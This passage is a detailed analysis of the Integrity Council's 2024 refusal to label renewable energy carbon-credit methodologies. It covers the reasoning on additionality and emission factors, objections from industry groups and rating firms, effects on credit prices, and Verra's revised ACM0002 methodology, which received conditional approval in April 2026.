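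Verra's program also accepted version 22.0 of ACM0002, which the rejection did not cover because it was too new. The Council had not approved version 22.0 either, so using it was not a way around the rejection.

The Council said in August 2024 that it was still assessing two more grid-connected methodologies. It did not name them, but they were almost certainly AM0123 and AMS-I.C, the only two without a decision in its table of grid-connected methodologies. AM0123 credits a renewable plant that supplies a particular facility, either over its own line or through the grid. AMS-I.C credits renewable heat, with or without electricity. The Council still listed no decision on either when it updated the table in August 2025, and neither was among the methodologies the Board considered in April 2026.

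Verra may have made a ruling on AM0123 unnecessary. It opened its program to the methodology only after the Council's decision, and announced at the same time that it would write a revised version with a stricter emission factor and submit the revision for assessment.

### Doubts about additionality

The Council keeps its evaluation reports confidential, so outsiders know its reasons mainly from the announcement and from three pages of observations that the Board published alongside it. The ICVCM describes the observations as non-binding and incomplete. They were meant to help programs write better methodologies.

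The Board began by noting that carbon market experts had questioned for several years whether many renewable projects were additional and whether anyone could show this transparently under the existing methodologies. As evidence, it cited the exclusions that Verra and Gold Standard adopted in 2019. These show that two programs had lost confidence in most new grid-connected projects, but they don't show what was wrong with the additionality tests. The studies of Indian and Chinese wind farms would have made a stronger case, but the Board did not cite them.

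The Board also noted that projects vary. Two wind farms can have the same turbines, sell the same electricity and use ACM0002, yet only one may need credits because its investors require a higher return. A methodology has to use evidence about their finances to distinguish them.

### Cost and market share

The working group suggested that two measures might help: the levelized cost of electricity and the penetration rate (a technology's share of the market). The Board called them potentially relevant but set no threshold for either.

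Neither levelized cost nor penetration rate can show whether a particular project needed credits. Levelized cost leaves out the price the plant will receive for its electricity. A high penetration rate suggests that developers can build without help, but it could also be the result of past help. Most Chinese wind projects from 2007 to 2012 received CDM finance, so wind power's growing share of the Chinese grid in those years is weak evidence of how much developers would have built without it.

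These measures are more useful as warnings. If a developer claims that solar power cannot attract investors in a country where it already supplies much of the electricity, an auditor should ask for unusually good evidence. The Board encouraged programs to consider specific guidance on how auditors should check penetration rates. Pedro Martins Barata, a co-chair of the Council's Expert Panel, called on international agencies to help develop more reliable models and data, without which even a well-written rule would be hard to apply.

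### Evidence that the CDM tools did not require

The Board's most specific criticism concerned five CDM tools for showing additionality.

| CDM tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Tool 1 | The general additionality test, based on returns or barriers and on common practice |
| Tool 2 | A similar test, combined with a procedure for choosing the baseline scenario |
| Tool 19 | A simpler test for very small projects |
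| Tool 21 | A simpler test for small projects |
| Tool 32 | A "positive list" of technologies that qualify automatically under certain conditions |

According to the Board, methodologies that use these tools "do not always have further evidential requirements" that would let the Council determine with confidence whether they meet its criteria. A methodology could make up for a weak tool by requiring more evidence, but these eight did not do so reliably enough. The Board did not claim that the tools pass mostly bad projects, or that no methodology could use them safely.

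The Board gave no examples, but one of the gaps is in Tool 1. After 2007, it no longer required project files to show whether credits raised a project's return enough, so a file could follow all the CDM's rules and still lack information the Council needs.

Positive lists require even less from the developer, and they become unreliable if nobody updates them as costs fall. In slides for a CDM Executive Board meeting, UNFCCC (2020) noted that there was still no standard process for updating the lists in individual methodologies. The list for small projects was due for review every three years, but this schedule appeared only in board meeting reports.

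CCQI also gave the methodologies low scores for whether they required developers to document, publicly and early enough, that they intended to use credits. On a scale of 1 to 5, ACM0002 scored 2 when developers used Tool 1 and 1 when they used Tool 32. AMS-I.D also scored 1. Without an early record, an auditor must rely mostly on what the developer later says about its motives.

### Emission factors that were too generous

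The Board also criticized some of the options for calculating grid emission factors because they did not appear conservative enough. The Council requires programs to count tonnes conservatively, so that they are more likely to issue too few credits than too many. This criticism would apply even if every project were additional.

The Board did not identify these options, but Verra's later changes suggest what they might be. The changes put more weight on the build margin, which covers recently built plants, and less on the operating margin. On the imaginary grid used earlier, equal weights gave an emission factor of 0.9 and earned the 50 MW wind farm 118,260 credits a year. If the build margin had three-quarters of the weight, the factor would be 0.85 and the wind farm would earn 111,690 credits, or 6,570 fewer.

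The August 2024 announcement gave only additionality as the reason for the rejections. But in its 2026 observations, the ICVCM recorded that in July 2024 it had also found some of the grid-connected methodologies, including ACM0002, in breach of its rules on counting tonnes. ACM0002 would therefore not have gained approval through a better additionality test alone.

### Suppressed demand

People who are very poor or have no electricity use less energy than they would if they could afford or obtain it. Carbon accountants call the difference suppressed demand. Some methodologies let developers count it in the baseline, so a project earns credits for replacing fuel that people would have burned if they had been better off.

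Suppose 1,000 rural households each burn 50 litres of kerosene a year for lighting. At 2.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, they emit 125 tonnes a year. A solar mini-grid replaces all the kerosene and gives each household as much light as 150 litres a year would have produced. If the methodology uses the 150 litres as its baseline, the developer receives 375 credits a year, although emissions have fallen by only 125 tonnes. If a company uses all 375 credits to offset its own emissions, 250 tonnes of those emissions are not actually offset, even if the mini-grid would not have been built without the credits.

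The argument for this allowance is good. Without it, the poorest villages earn the fewest credits because they are poor. As their incomes rise, they might also buy diesel generators, so a mini-grid built now could prevent future emissions. But a forecast of future diesel use is a weak basis for offsetting a tonne that a company emits today. If the aim is to bring electricity to poor villages, a grant would do it without permitting extra emissions elsewhere.

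The Board did not reject suppressed demand altogether. It observed that programs may not apply it conservatively enough, and invited them to consider work under way for the Article 6.4 mechanism, the UN's successor to the CDM. That work was unfinished too. A 2024 meeting report from the mechanism's expert panel, published by the UNFCCC, lists the suppressed demand standard as "work in progress".

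### The Board's argument

The observations do not set out a formal argument, but together with the Council's criteria they imply this one:

1. The Council can approve a methodology only if its rules make developers demonstrate additionality reliably.
2. Some renewable projects need credit revenue and others do not, so the type of project does not settle the matter.
3. The existing methodologies do not always require enough evidence to tell these projects apart.
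4. The Council assesses methodologies, not individual projects, so it cannot tell them apart itself.
5. The Council therefore cannot approve these methodologies, and none of their credits can carry the label.

None of these steps depends on the claim that renewable projects are non-additional. If all of them were, the second premise would be false.

Press coverage made the decision sound more like a verdict on the credits themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Carbon Market Faces Upheaval as 32% of All Credits Fail Test* (2024) and Insurance Journal's *Nearly a Third of Carbon Credits Fail New Benchmark Test* (2024) both reported that credits had failed, although the Council had tested the rules behind them. Changemakr pointed to the collapse in renewable energy costs since developers first used the methodologies. This is important background, but it could easily lead a reader to conclude that the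 Council had declared renewable energy too profitable to need credits.

Falling costs matter less directly to the argument. Wind and solar power had become profitable in many countries while credits had become almost worthless, so the Board could not assume that such projects needed the money from credits. On the day before the announcement, renewable energy credits were trading at $1.40, according to S&P Global's *Renewable energy projects 'fail to meet high-integrity label'* (2024). At that price, credits would add $1.26 to the $60 that the example wind farm earns per megawatt-hour, an increase of about 2%. If hardly anyone had been able to build a wind farm without credits, the Board might have used its power to approve a methodology on outside evidence despite weak rules.

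But falling costs cannot explain every rejection. Cheaper turbines and solar panels do little for a biomass plant, which still has to buy fuel, or for geothermal heating. A mini-grid in a poor village may be hard to finance however cheap the panels are. All eight methodologies came from the CDM and shared the weaknesses of its rules. Verra also attributed the decision to these weaknesses, and began revising the CDM's additionality tools and its method for calculating grid emission factors. The conditional approval of a revised ACM0002 in April 2026, set out in the ICVCM's *Decision* (2026), also supports this explanation.

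Project ratings also suggest that the problem was widespread but not universal. Goodman and Ramesh (2024) report in *Second wave of CCP labels focuses on renewables* that their ratings agency, BeZero Carbon, had found a significant risk to additionality in 90% of the 123 renewable projects it had assessed. The decision made 105 of the 123 ineligible for the label. A significant risk does not prove that a project was non-additional, and BeZero has an interest in showing that projects differ in quality because it sells ratings of individual projects. Its figures are still consistent with the Board's view that a minority of projects might deserve the label and that the methodologies could not identify them.

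### Could the Board have approved some of the credits?

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Even if the rules fail to separate good projects from bad ones, the Board can approve a methodology on the condition that projects meet a further test, as it did for landfill methane on the same day.

The ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2024) allows landfill projects with a capacity of up to 10 MW to generate electricity under AMS-I.A or AMS-I.D, two of the eight rejected methodologies. This seems to be an exception to the Council's rule that one rejected methodology disqualifies a project that combines several. The Council probably allowed it because most of a landfill project's climate benefit comes from destroying methane, and a small generator earns too little to pay for collecting the gas. The Board was apparently willing to accept a flawed methodology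 for a type of project it had less reason to doubt.

The Council could also have approved only some wind and solar projects, such as those in the Least Developed Countries, where Verra and Gold Standard still accepted them. The Board did not publicly explain why it chose not to. Barata gave a possible reason when discussing a forest methodology that the Council had approved only for certain projects. Barata told Fastmarkets (*ACR’s ARR methodology approved under ICVCM’s CCPs*) that other projects might also be good, but the Council could not find a way to identify those with a very low risk of being non-additional.

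A list of countries would not have solved this problem for renewable energy. Poor countries also have profitable hydro plants, and some projects there have guaranteed prices or cheap loans from development banks. A condition based on each project's finances would have been better, but many existing projects had never had to provide the necessary evidence. The Board's refusal was therefore reasonable for the large grid-connected plants. Its published reasons are much less substantial for mini-grids and off-grid users, where high costs and poor customers make it more plausible that projects depended on credits. Suppressed demand could justify refusing those credits too, but the Board did not say how much this contributed to the rejection of either methodology.

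### Why old plants lost access too

Unlike the exclusions of 2019, the Council's decision also applied to plants that were already registered. It covered every version of ACM0002 back to the first, which took effect in 2004, so neither a wind farm that opened in 2008 nor one that opened in 2020 could use the label.

This would make little sense if the Council had rejected the credits because renewable energy is cheap now, since later prices don't affect why a developer built an old plant. Some plants that lost access to the label may well have needed the credit revenue when their owners built them.

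The decision makes sense if the fault lies in the tests, because the old plants had passed the same kind of test. Suppose that ten wind farms from 2008 have equally good paperwork, but only three needed credits. The Council can label all ten and mislead buyers about seven, or label none and deny three developers a label they deserve. It cannot label just the three, because nothing in the files distinguishes them. The label is supposed to assure buyers that each credit represents a real tonne, so the Council had to label none.

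The two programs were also deciding whether plants could earn credits, while the Council was deciding whether those credits could carry its label. Verra and Gold Standard had promised the owners of registered plants that they could earn credits for a set number of years, and developers may have relied on that promise. The Council had never promised anyone a label. Its refusal did not cancel any credits or stop the plants from earning more, although their owners could no longer expect the higher price that a label might bring.

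### Gas leaks and a label that expires

On the day it announced the rejections, the Council also announced its approval of AM0023, a CDM methodology for finding and repairing leaks in gas systems. The approval applies only to version 4.0 and only to a project's first crediting period. It covered about 19 million unretired credits from projects in Bangladesh, or 2.6% of the market. Verra applied the label to 23.4 million credits, including some that buyers had already retired.

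The case for additionality was stronger for leak repair than for wind power, but still open to dispute. A gas company that repairs its pipes can sell the gas it no longer loses, and the ICVCM's *Leak Detection & Repair in Gas Systems* lists this saving among the benefits. Unlike with wind power, credits can add a lot to this income, because methane is such a potent greenhouse gas. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so keeping it in the pipe can earn about 28 credits, worth $56 at $2 each. If gas sells for $4 per million British thermal units of energy, the tonne itself is worth about $210, so credits raise the company's income from the repair by about 27%. For the example wind farm, credits at the same price add 3% to revenue.

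AM0023 also appears to rely on one of the tools that the Board criticised, since CCQI's *Application of the methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* for AM0023 lists Tool 2 among its sources. Approving AM0023 is compatible with the Board's reasoning, because the Board objected to methodologies that use the tools without requiring enough further evidence. But the Board did not explain why the evidence was sufficient for gas leaks and not for wind farms. The approval suggests that the Board's view of the underlying economics affected how much proof it demanded.

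The Council limited the approval because it expected the law to change. Amy Merrill, its chief executive, called the approval "a stop gap before regulation is widely in place" and said that gas companies should be responsible for repairing their own leaks. The methodology applies in lower-income countries, where pipes are often old and governments have yet to regulate leaks. Once a government enforces a rule requiring repairs, those repairs are no longer additional.

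New wind farms usually stop needing credits because costs fall. This happens at different times in different countries, and no single event, such as a new law, marks the change. This may be one reason the Council could approve leak repair for a limited time but wanted a better test for renewable energy.

The time limit is simple, but it may end too early or too late. If a country never regulates leaks, a project that still depends on credits will lose the label after its first crediting period. If a country starts to enforce a law halfway through the period, the time limit alone will not stop the credits, so buyers must rely on the program to notice the law and act on it. Developers are still seeking credits for this work. In April 2026, the Article 6.4 mechanism received a proposed methodology, UNFCCC's *Leak detection and repair in natural gas transmission and distribution systems* (2026).

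## Objections, replies and effects on the market

Few of the affected organisations defended the old additionality tests of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), and Verra began rewriting them. Most objections were to the scope of the refusal, which covered every project that used the eight methodologies, including projects in poor countries and plants built before the Council existed.

### Whole methodologies or single projects

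Gold Standard argued that additionality should be assessed "at a project-level" rather than through a blanket judgment on a methodology, according to Eco-Business' *No high integrity label for carbon credits*. Abatable similarly argued in *ICVCM rejects renewables methodologies* (2024) that a developer who makes cautious assumptions can run a sound project under a weak methodology.

MSCI, which had rated more than 1,700 renewable projects, called the decision "somewhat blunt". It scored 78% of them below three out of five, compared with 30% of other projects, and no other type of project did worse. But about 370 renewable projects scored three or more, and the decision made no exception for them. MSCI sells these ratings and Abatable sells help with choosing projects, so both gain if buyers think a methodology-wide label is not enough.

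A project can score three overall even if it did not need credits. MSCI's overall score combines additionality with four other criteria: how well a project measures its reductions, whether they last, what other benefits it brings, and its legal and ethical risks. If all five counted equally, a wind farm with one out of five for additionality and four for everything else would score 3.4. Renewable projects do well on permanence because they store no carbon that could escape, and on measurement because meters record electricity accurately, although an inflated grid emission factor would still overstate their reductions.

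The Council replied that it assesses programs and methodologies rather than individual projects, and that the old methodologies could not reliably distinguish between projects. This reply to Gold Standard is convincing, because auditors had already examined each of Gold Standard's projects using the tests that the Board found inadequate, and more of the same assessment would not have helped. Gold Standard had also judged whole classes of project in 2019, when it excluded most new plants in upper-middle-income countries.

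MSCI's criticism is harder to dismiss, since a ratings agency can consider evidence that a methodology did not require. The Council could have made a good independent rating a condition of the label. But it would then have relied on private companies' opinions of some 1,700 renewable projects, whereas it had only about 100 methodologies to assess for the entire market. For many older plants, the best evidence of what the developer was thinking has probably disappeared.

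### Money for poor countries

Verra told Eco-Business that credits "can still make the difference between new coal and new clean energy" in the least developed countries. Gold Standard said renewable projects in many places still depended on carbon funding.

The Council agreed that some projects needed help. Its chair, Annette Nazareth, said in the announcement that many of the poorest countries still struggled to attract investment and that projects financed by credits had a role there. The Council invited programs to submit better methodologies and promised a new expert group on how renewable projects prove additionality and count their emission reductions. The two sides disagreed about whether a flawed test was good enough to use until someone wrote a better one.

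The refusal probably had little effect on large plants in the poorest countries. Most renewable credits come from Turkey, India and China, according to S&P Global's *COMMODITIES 2025* (2024), and none of these is a Least Developed Country. Credits would also add little to a plant's income. At $1.40 per credit, the price just before the announcement, the 50 MW wind farm from the earlier example would earn about $166,000 a year from credits and $7.9 million from electricity. A label also does not commit buyers to purchase credits in advance. According to MSCI, projects with such high construction costs need that commitment, because a developer can hardly base an investment on credits that it may never sell.

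The objection is stronger for village mini-grids and solar panels in off-grid homes. MSCI found that very small and off-grid projects, along with plants that make energy from organic waste, tended to score highest among renewable projects. But in August 2026, two years after the decision, the Council's updated status table still listed the rejected mini-grid and off-grid methodologies as failing and showed no approved replacement for either. A Gold Standard methodology for solar lighting was still under assessment. The stricter methodology that the Council approved in April 2026 covers only plants that feed a grid. An invitation to write better rules is a fair reply in principle, but it has not yet helped these projects.

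### Credits issued under older rules

Gold Standard also argued that credits issued before the Council published its framework in 2023 should only have to meet the highest standard that existed when they were certified. A developer who registered a wind farm in 2010, for example, could not have followed the 2023 rules.

That would be a good argument against a penalty, such as making the developer repay its credit revenue. It is a weaker argument against denying a label, which today's buyers use to judge what they are getting. A company that retires a 2012 credit in 2025 makes its climate claim in 2025, and the best standard available in 2012 has no bearing on whether the wind farm needed credits. The weaknesses of the CDM's tests were also known by then. Schneider, who reviewed 93 projects, had called for substantial improvements in 2009.

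Verra had recently opened a consultation on a procedure that would let owners of existing plants switch to its updated tools, recalculate their emission reductions and so qualify for the label. This was fairer than labelling every old credit, because each developer would have to supply the missing evidence. However, when the ICVCM approved Verra's revised methodology in April 2026, it announced that no credits already issued would qualify.

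The rejection also gave critics a new reason to question the climate claims of companies that had already bought credits, though it did not invalidate those claims. Abatable estimated that buyers held 374 million renewable credits in addition to the 236 million unretired ones, with notable volumes in aviation, car making, oil and gas, logistics and pharmaceuticals.

### Too late, or still too lenient

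The decision can also be criticized as overdue. The ICVCM itself cited the exclusions of 2019, almost five years earlier, and Huenteler and Chan had published their doubts about Chinese wind farms in 2016.

The Council bears little blame for this delay, since it started work only in 2021 and ruled on renewable energy a year after completing its framework. Verra and Gold Standard could have re-examined their registered plants in 2019 but chose not to.

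The news article *ICVCM Axes Renewable Energy Carbon Credits from CCP Label* also mentions complaints from unnamed critics that the label still admitted weak credits, because the first projects to qualify, in June 2024, were not additional either. Those projects captured methane from landfills or destroyed gases that damage the ozone layer. The complaint is plausible for large landfills that sell electricity, but the Council's 10 MW limit excludes those. It is much less plausible for the destruction of old refrigerants, which usually brings in no revenue except from credits.

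### A price already in decline

The refusal did not cancel any credits or ban their sale, so it could affect the market only by changing demand. Analysts expected prices to fall further. Amy Merrill, the Council's chief executive, said in a Reuters interview carried by Insurance Journal that the Council did not speculate about prices.

The table uses prices from Platts, the part of S&P Global that assesses commodity prices. The January 2024 figure is derived from the 39% fall that S&P Global reported for that year.

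| Date | Price per renewable credit | Average monthly change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2.90 | – |
| 2 January 2024 | about $1.80 | −9% |
| 5 August 2024, the day before the announcement | $1.40 | −3.5% |
| 20 December 2024 | $1.10 | −5% |
| 21 April 2025 | $1.00 | −2% |

The price had halved in the year before the announcement. It fell another 21% in the four and a half months afterwards, somewhat faster than earlier in 2024 but more slowly than in late 2023. If it had kept falling at the earlier 2024 rate of 3.5% a month, it would have reached about $1.19 by 20 December. By this rough estimate, the earlier trend explains 21 cents of the 30-cent drop, and the decision could explain at most the other nine.

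Even those nine cents may have had other causes. S&P Global's sources said the decision had reduced demand and worsened the existing glut, but they also described problems unrelated to the Council. In 2023 the Indian government excluded these credits from trading between countries under Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement. On 6 December 2024 the UN's aviation agency confirmed that only renewable projects of up to 15 MW could supply the current phase of its airline offsetting scheme, which runs to the end of 2026. One developer said this left virtually no supply.

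On the other hand, measuring from the day of the announcement could understate the Council's influence. In March 2024, Abatable forecast a low or medium chance of approval for the renewable methodologies. Traders who expected a refusal would have paid less for the credits months in advance, and that effect would appear in the table as part of the earlier decline.

Buyers were also moving away from other credits with poor ratings. MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025* gives an average price for credits that the company rates BBB or above, which rose from $5.60 in 2024 to $6.80 in 2025. Subtracting the reported price gap between these and lower-rated credits suggests that the lower-rated ones fell from about $2.70 to $1.70. The lower-rated group includes many types of project, so the Council's ruling on renewable energy cannot explain the whole shift. The ruling probably reinforced a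 change in buyers' preferences that had already begun.

Prices have shown no sign of recovery since then. In January 2026 Argus Media put a 2020 credit from Indian solar power at $0.50 and reported that prices for Turkish wind credits were falling. Older credits tend to be cheaper, so the Indian figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Companies that still use renewable credits

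Companies retired 3.5 million renewable energy credits in March 2025, 34% fewer than in March 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Renewable energy was still the largest source of retired credits that month because demand for other types had also weakened.

Renewable energy's market share has declined gradually over longer periods. MSCI found that it accounted for more than a third of retirements in 2021 and 2022 but less than a quarter in 2025. The value of the renewable credits that companies retired fell by more than 25% in 2025, although retirements across the market rose by 3%.

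Sylvera's *Carbon Market Data Snapshot Q2 2026* (2026) gives a higher share, 31%, for the second quarter of 2026. The increase may reflect differences in what Sylvera and MSCI count rather than a revival. MSCI's total for 2025 was 202 million retirements, including credits that companies used in California's compulsory carbon market. Climate Focus, a consultancy, counted only 173 million for the same year, according to Green.earth's *integrity focus shapes carbon credit market valuations in 2025*. Fifty million renewable credits would be 25% of MSCI's total and 29% of Climate Focus's. Climate Impact X's *CIX Intelligence 2025 Market Pulse* shows that trading was also steady, with wind, solar and hydro making up 26% to 32% of market activity throughout 2025 and ending the year about where they had started.

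Much of the remaining demand is due to low prices. One trader told S&P Global that cheap credits might attract companies wanting to offset the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which are often much larger than their own. A Turkish developer said that renewable credits were the most common choice in tenders, where sellers had to be very competitive. Other buyers stayed with projects they already knew. Some had investigated projects at their own expense, in effect doing the project-level assessment that Gold Standard had recommended. In March 2025 these buyers paid slightly more for credits from those projects, and the average price rose by 5.7% that month.

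Some sellers began to withdraw from the market. S&P Global reported that Turkish developers were selling off their stocks and were reluctant to extend their crediting periods. An Indian developer had stopped issuing credits because bids no longer covered the costs. Green.earth, again citing Climate Focus, put renewable issuances in 2025 at 62 million credits, 18% fewer than in 2024. MSCI's figures imply that companies retired about 50 million, so the stock of unused renewable credits probably still grew.

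### What the label is worth

Developers lost little by missing the label if buyers would not have paid more for labelled credits, and at first hardly any would. S&P Global's sources described the premium in 2024 as minimal and trading in labelled credits as sparse, and one broker expected it to take a couple of years to develop. Breilean and To (2025), writing for S&P Global, counted 3.42 million retirements of labelled methane and industrial-gas credits in 2024 and saw the first premiums appearing.

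The ICVCM's *The Core Carbon Principles Impact Report 2025* (2025) is more positive. It cites an analysis by Calyx Global, a ratings company, and ClearBlue Markets, an advisory firm, which found a premium "averaging up to 25%". It also cites a 35% rise in the price of landfill gas credits after the Council approved them in 2024. That rise is weak evidence of a premium, because S&P Global found that Turkish landfill credits without the label also rose in price that year, by 23%. The Council's funders are mostly foundations, not crediting programs, but it has an interest in showing that its label works.

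Carbon Pulse's *Quality-tagged carbon credit prices triple year-on-year in Q1* (2026) reported that labelled credits cost more than three times as much in early 2026 as in 2025. A change in the mix of credits may explain some of this increase. For example, if 100 labelled landfill credits sell for $4 each, and 50 newly approved forest credits then sell for $20 each, the average price of a labelled credit rises from $4 to $9.33, although no credit has become more expensive. A reliable estimate of how much the label adds to the price would compare labelled and unlabelled credits of the same type, age and country.

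A premium of 25%, or 35 cents on a $1.40 credit, would have made little difference to most renewable projects. The example wind farm would have gained about $41,000 a year, equal to half a percent of its income from electricity. The refusal therefore cost owners of old plants little, unless it also lowered the price of their unlabelled credits.

### How far the label reaches

The Council has approved many more methodologies since August 2024.

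| Date | Methodologies approved | Credits eligible for the label |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 | 27 million unretired |
| November 2025 | 36 | 51 million unretired |
| April 2026 | 40 | 107 million, of which 63 million were still available |
| July 2026 | 41 | 115 million |

The July figures come from the ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces CCP-Eligible program decisions*. Those decisions also raised the number of approved programs to 13. By mid-August the Council's status table listed 45 approved methodologies. The 2026 totals include credits that companies have already retired or cancelled, so they cannot be compared with the 236 million unretired credits that the Council rejected in 2024. The comparable figure for April 2026 is 63 million.

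The Council had refused 25 methodologies by April 2026, and the total was the same in July. Its status table lists each of the eight renewable methodologies twice, once for Verra and once for Gold Standard. If the total includes both listings, they make up 16 of the 25 refusals.

Labelled credits make up a larger share of new credits than of the market as a whole. One-fifth of the credits issued in the first half of 2026 carried the label, the highest share so far, according to Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2026 H1* (2026). Total issuance had fallen by about a third, to just under 100 million credits, so roughly 20 million were labelled. At the end of 2025, more than a billion credits of all types remained unused. The 63 million labelled credits available in April 2026 equalled only about 6% of that stock.

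## The rewritten method and its conditional approval in April 2026

Verra started replacing the rejected rules within weeks. It opened a consultation on two additionality tools on 21 August 2024 and published them on 14 October. *VT0008 Additionality Assessment* (2024) replaces Tool 1, the general additionality test of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). *VT0009 Combined Baseline and Additionality Assessment* replaces Tool 2. It has the same steps as VT0008, but developers also use it to choose the baseline scenario.

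Wind farm developers have to use a particular tool only if their methodology requires it, so Verra also had to revise ACM0002, the methodology for large grid-connected plants. It invited comments on a draft, *M0333 Revision to ACM0002 Grid-Connected Electricity Generation from Renewable Sources* (2025), and hired two outside experts to review it. The final version, *VMR0017 Grid-connected electricity generation from renewable sources (ACM0002 Revision)* (2026), took effect on 23 April 2026. The Integrity Council approved it a week later, with one condition. VMR0017 amends ACM0002 rather than replacing it, so developers still follow version 22.0 of ACM0002 wherever VMR0017 does not change it.

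### No more choice of argument

Under the CDM's tool, a developer could argue either that a project was a poor investment or that some other barrier would stop it. VT0008 still offers this choice in general, but VMR0017 removes it for power plants. Their developers must now pass three tests: regulatory surplus, investment analysis and common practice analysis. The ICVCM said the new tools made testing individual projects more reliable, and gave this combination of tests as an example.

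The loss of barrier analysis will affect few large projects, since hardly any CDM developers had relied on it alone after 2009. It matters most in very poor countries. For projects there, VT0008 has a simplified barrier analysis in which an independent expert's opinion can make up for missing data, but developers using VMR0017 cannot use it. They can still enter a risk as a cost in the investment analysis if an insurer or another third party supports the figure, but this does not help a wind farm that no bank will finance at any interest rate.

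Verra also ruled out the CDM's "positive list" of technologies that qualify automatically. When Ellis (2025) asked why in *Independent Expert Report*, Verra replied that the lists had expired in March 2025 and that the UN was unlikely to update them.

### Tighter rules on the figures

Like the Council's criteria, VT0008 requires the figures in an investment analysis to match what the developer told its own managers, investors and lenders. The figures must also date from the time of the investment decision. The developer submits a spreadsheet with readable formulas, which Verra publishes except for any parts it accepts as commercially sensitive. Subsidies and tax benefits count as income, as does the plant's remaining value if the analysis ends before the plant wears out.

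ACM0002 adds a rule that developers of new plants must normally assume the highest electricity price they could get for supplying the grid. ABEEólica, the Brazilian wind industry association, objected that this was subjective in a country with several kinds of power contract, and suggested a reference to auction prices. Verra did not change the rule, according to its *Summary of Public Consultation* on VMR0017. The rule is imprecise but still useful, because a developer that could sell power at $66 per megawatt-hour may no longer write $60 in its application, though an auditor would have to know about the higher price to enforce this.

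Developers must also vary every input that makes up more than a fifth of total costs or revenue, by at least 10% in each direction unless they have market data to support another range. If a variation lifts the project's return without credits above the benchmark, the auditor has to judge how likely it is and consider whether several inputs might move together. This is an improvement, because the CDM developers whom Cames and colleagues sampled had ignored such combinations. But a fragile result does not automatically disqualify a project. If the 50 MW wind farm from the earlier example sold its power for 10% more, it would return 10.3% without credits, and an auditor could still pass it after judging that price improbable.

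Transition Finance, a respondent to the consultation on the two tools, doubted that any rules of this kind would work. It compared the additionality test to an exam that people can retake until they learn which answers pass. It argued that developers know more about their projects than auditors do, and it would have preferred positive lists or performance benchmarks. Verra's *Summary of Public Consultation* on the tools records only a promise to consider this for future updates. Published spreadsheets should reduce the problem because researchers and competitors can check them against other projects, but they cannot reveal figures that a developer withholds.

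### A required return for each country

VT0008 ties the benchmark to the cost of capital in the project's country and sector. For a return on the whole project, the formula is:

benchmark = cost of equity × share of equity + cost of debt × (1 − tax rate) × share of debt

Equity is the owners' money, and its cost is the return they require. Developers can estimate this return from government bond rates, the views of bankers and investors, stock market data, or an official benchmark that investors use in practice. They can also look it up in a table that covers most developing countries. The table starts from 5.8%, based on long-run American bond and share returns after inflation, and adds a premium for the risk of investing in each country. If developers have no reliable information on how similar projects are financed, they must assume half equity and half debt.

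The next table applies these default values to the 50 MW wind farm, which returns 8.6% without credits and 11.1% with credits at $10 each. The costs of debt are invented, and the example ignores tax and inflation.

| Country | Default cost of equity | Assumed cost of debt | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9.13% | 6% | 7.6% | Profitable without credits |
| Bangladesh | 12.63% | 7.5% | 10.1% | Profitable only with credits |
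| Zambia | 24.01% | 12% | 18.0% | Unprofitable even with credits |

With these figures, the wind farm is not additional in India. In Zambia, credits would have to sell for about $41 to raise its return to 18%. Projects in the riskiest countries can therefore easily show that they are unprofitable against the country benchmarks, but they will find it hard to show that credits would make them profitable.

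Developers can still choose the method that gives the highest benchmark. But an Indian developer who claimed that wind investors required a 15% return would now have to explain why the default figure was so much lower.

### Fewer credits for the same electricity

The Council had faulted ACM0002's rules for the grid emission factor, and VMR0017 also replaces these with a new tool, VT0011. According to the ICVCM, VT0011 weights the operating and build margins more conservatively. Its data for both margins also include plants that earn credits. The original ACM0002 left other CDM plants out of the build margin.

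On the imaginary grid used earlier, the newest plants generate 3 million MWh and emit 2.4 million tonnes, so the build margin is 0.8. Suppose the old rule had left out credited wind farms that generate another 1 million MWh. Including them lowers the build margin to 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6. If the build margin also has three-quarters of the weight, a figure chosen for illustration, the emission factor becomes:

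0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7 tonnes per MWh

The 50 MW wind farm would then earn 91,980 credits a year instead of 118,260.

This also makes the additionality test harder to pass, because fewer credits bring in less money. The price per credit the wind farm needs to reach a 10% return rises from about $5.60 to about $7.20.

One known error remains. Governments publish grid data late, so VT0011 sometimes allows developers to use data from an earlier year than the one in which the plant generated its electricity. If the data give 0.9 but the grid has since improved to 0.8, the wind farm receives 12.5% too many credits. The equivalent tool in the Article 6.4 mechanism adjusts for the expected decline. The Board invited programs to consider such an adjustment for future versions but did not make it a condition of approval. Verra's 2025 draft would have required developers who wanted the label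 to recalculate both margins every year, but neither the Council's condition nor Verra's list of extra criteria for the label includes that requirement.

Verra also made smaller changes. Developers must now count emissions from building and dismantling the plant, which the first versions of ACM0002 let them ignore, and leaks of powerful greenhouse gases from fire suppression systems in batteries. But for electricity that batteries and pumped storage draw from the grid, Castro (2025), in *Independent Expert Report*, found the draft less cautious than the CDM's rule, which used a high figure of 1.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Verra listed the issue for VT0011's next revision, and Castro accepted the delay because it would affect few projects.

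### India and Brazil become eligible again

VMR0017 reverses much of what Verra decided in 2019. Verra announced that wind, solar and geothermal plants now qualify in every country that the World Bank classes as low-income or middle-income. This readmits India, China, Vietnam and Brazil. The Council's approval also covers small hydro, wave and tidal plants, but Verra did not extend the longer list of countries to them.

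Ellis asked whether rich countries could qualify too, under a stricter test. Verra answered that these countries had mature energy markets and enough finance, so projects there would not be additional. A similar argument could apply to wind power in India, and Verra came close to making it.

In the consultation, Viviid Green argued that Indian wind power still needed help, although Indian solar power might not. It said India had built only about 46 of a possible 302 gigawatts of wind capacity and was adding less than 2 gigawatts a year because wind farms were expensive, slow to develop and hard to finance. Verra replied that India already had the fifth or sixth most wind capacity in the world and that its market had matured. It added that problems such as congested grids "might or might not require carbon finance support". Verra kept India eligible for both technologies and said only that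 it might consider Viviid Green's suggestion to scrutinise technologies separately.

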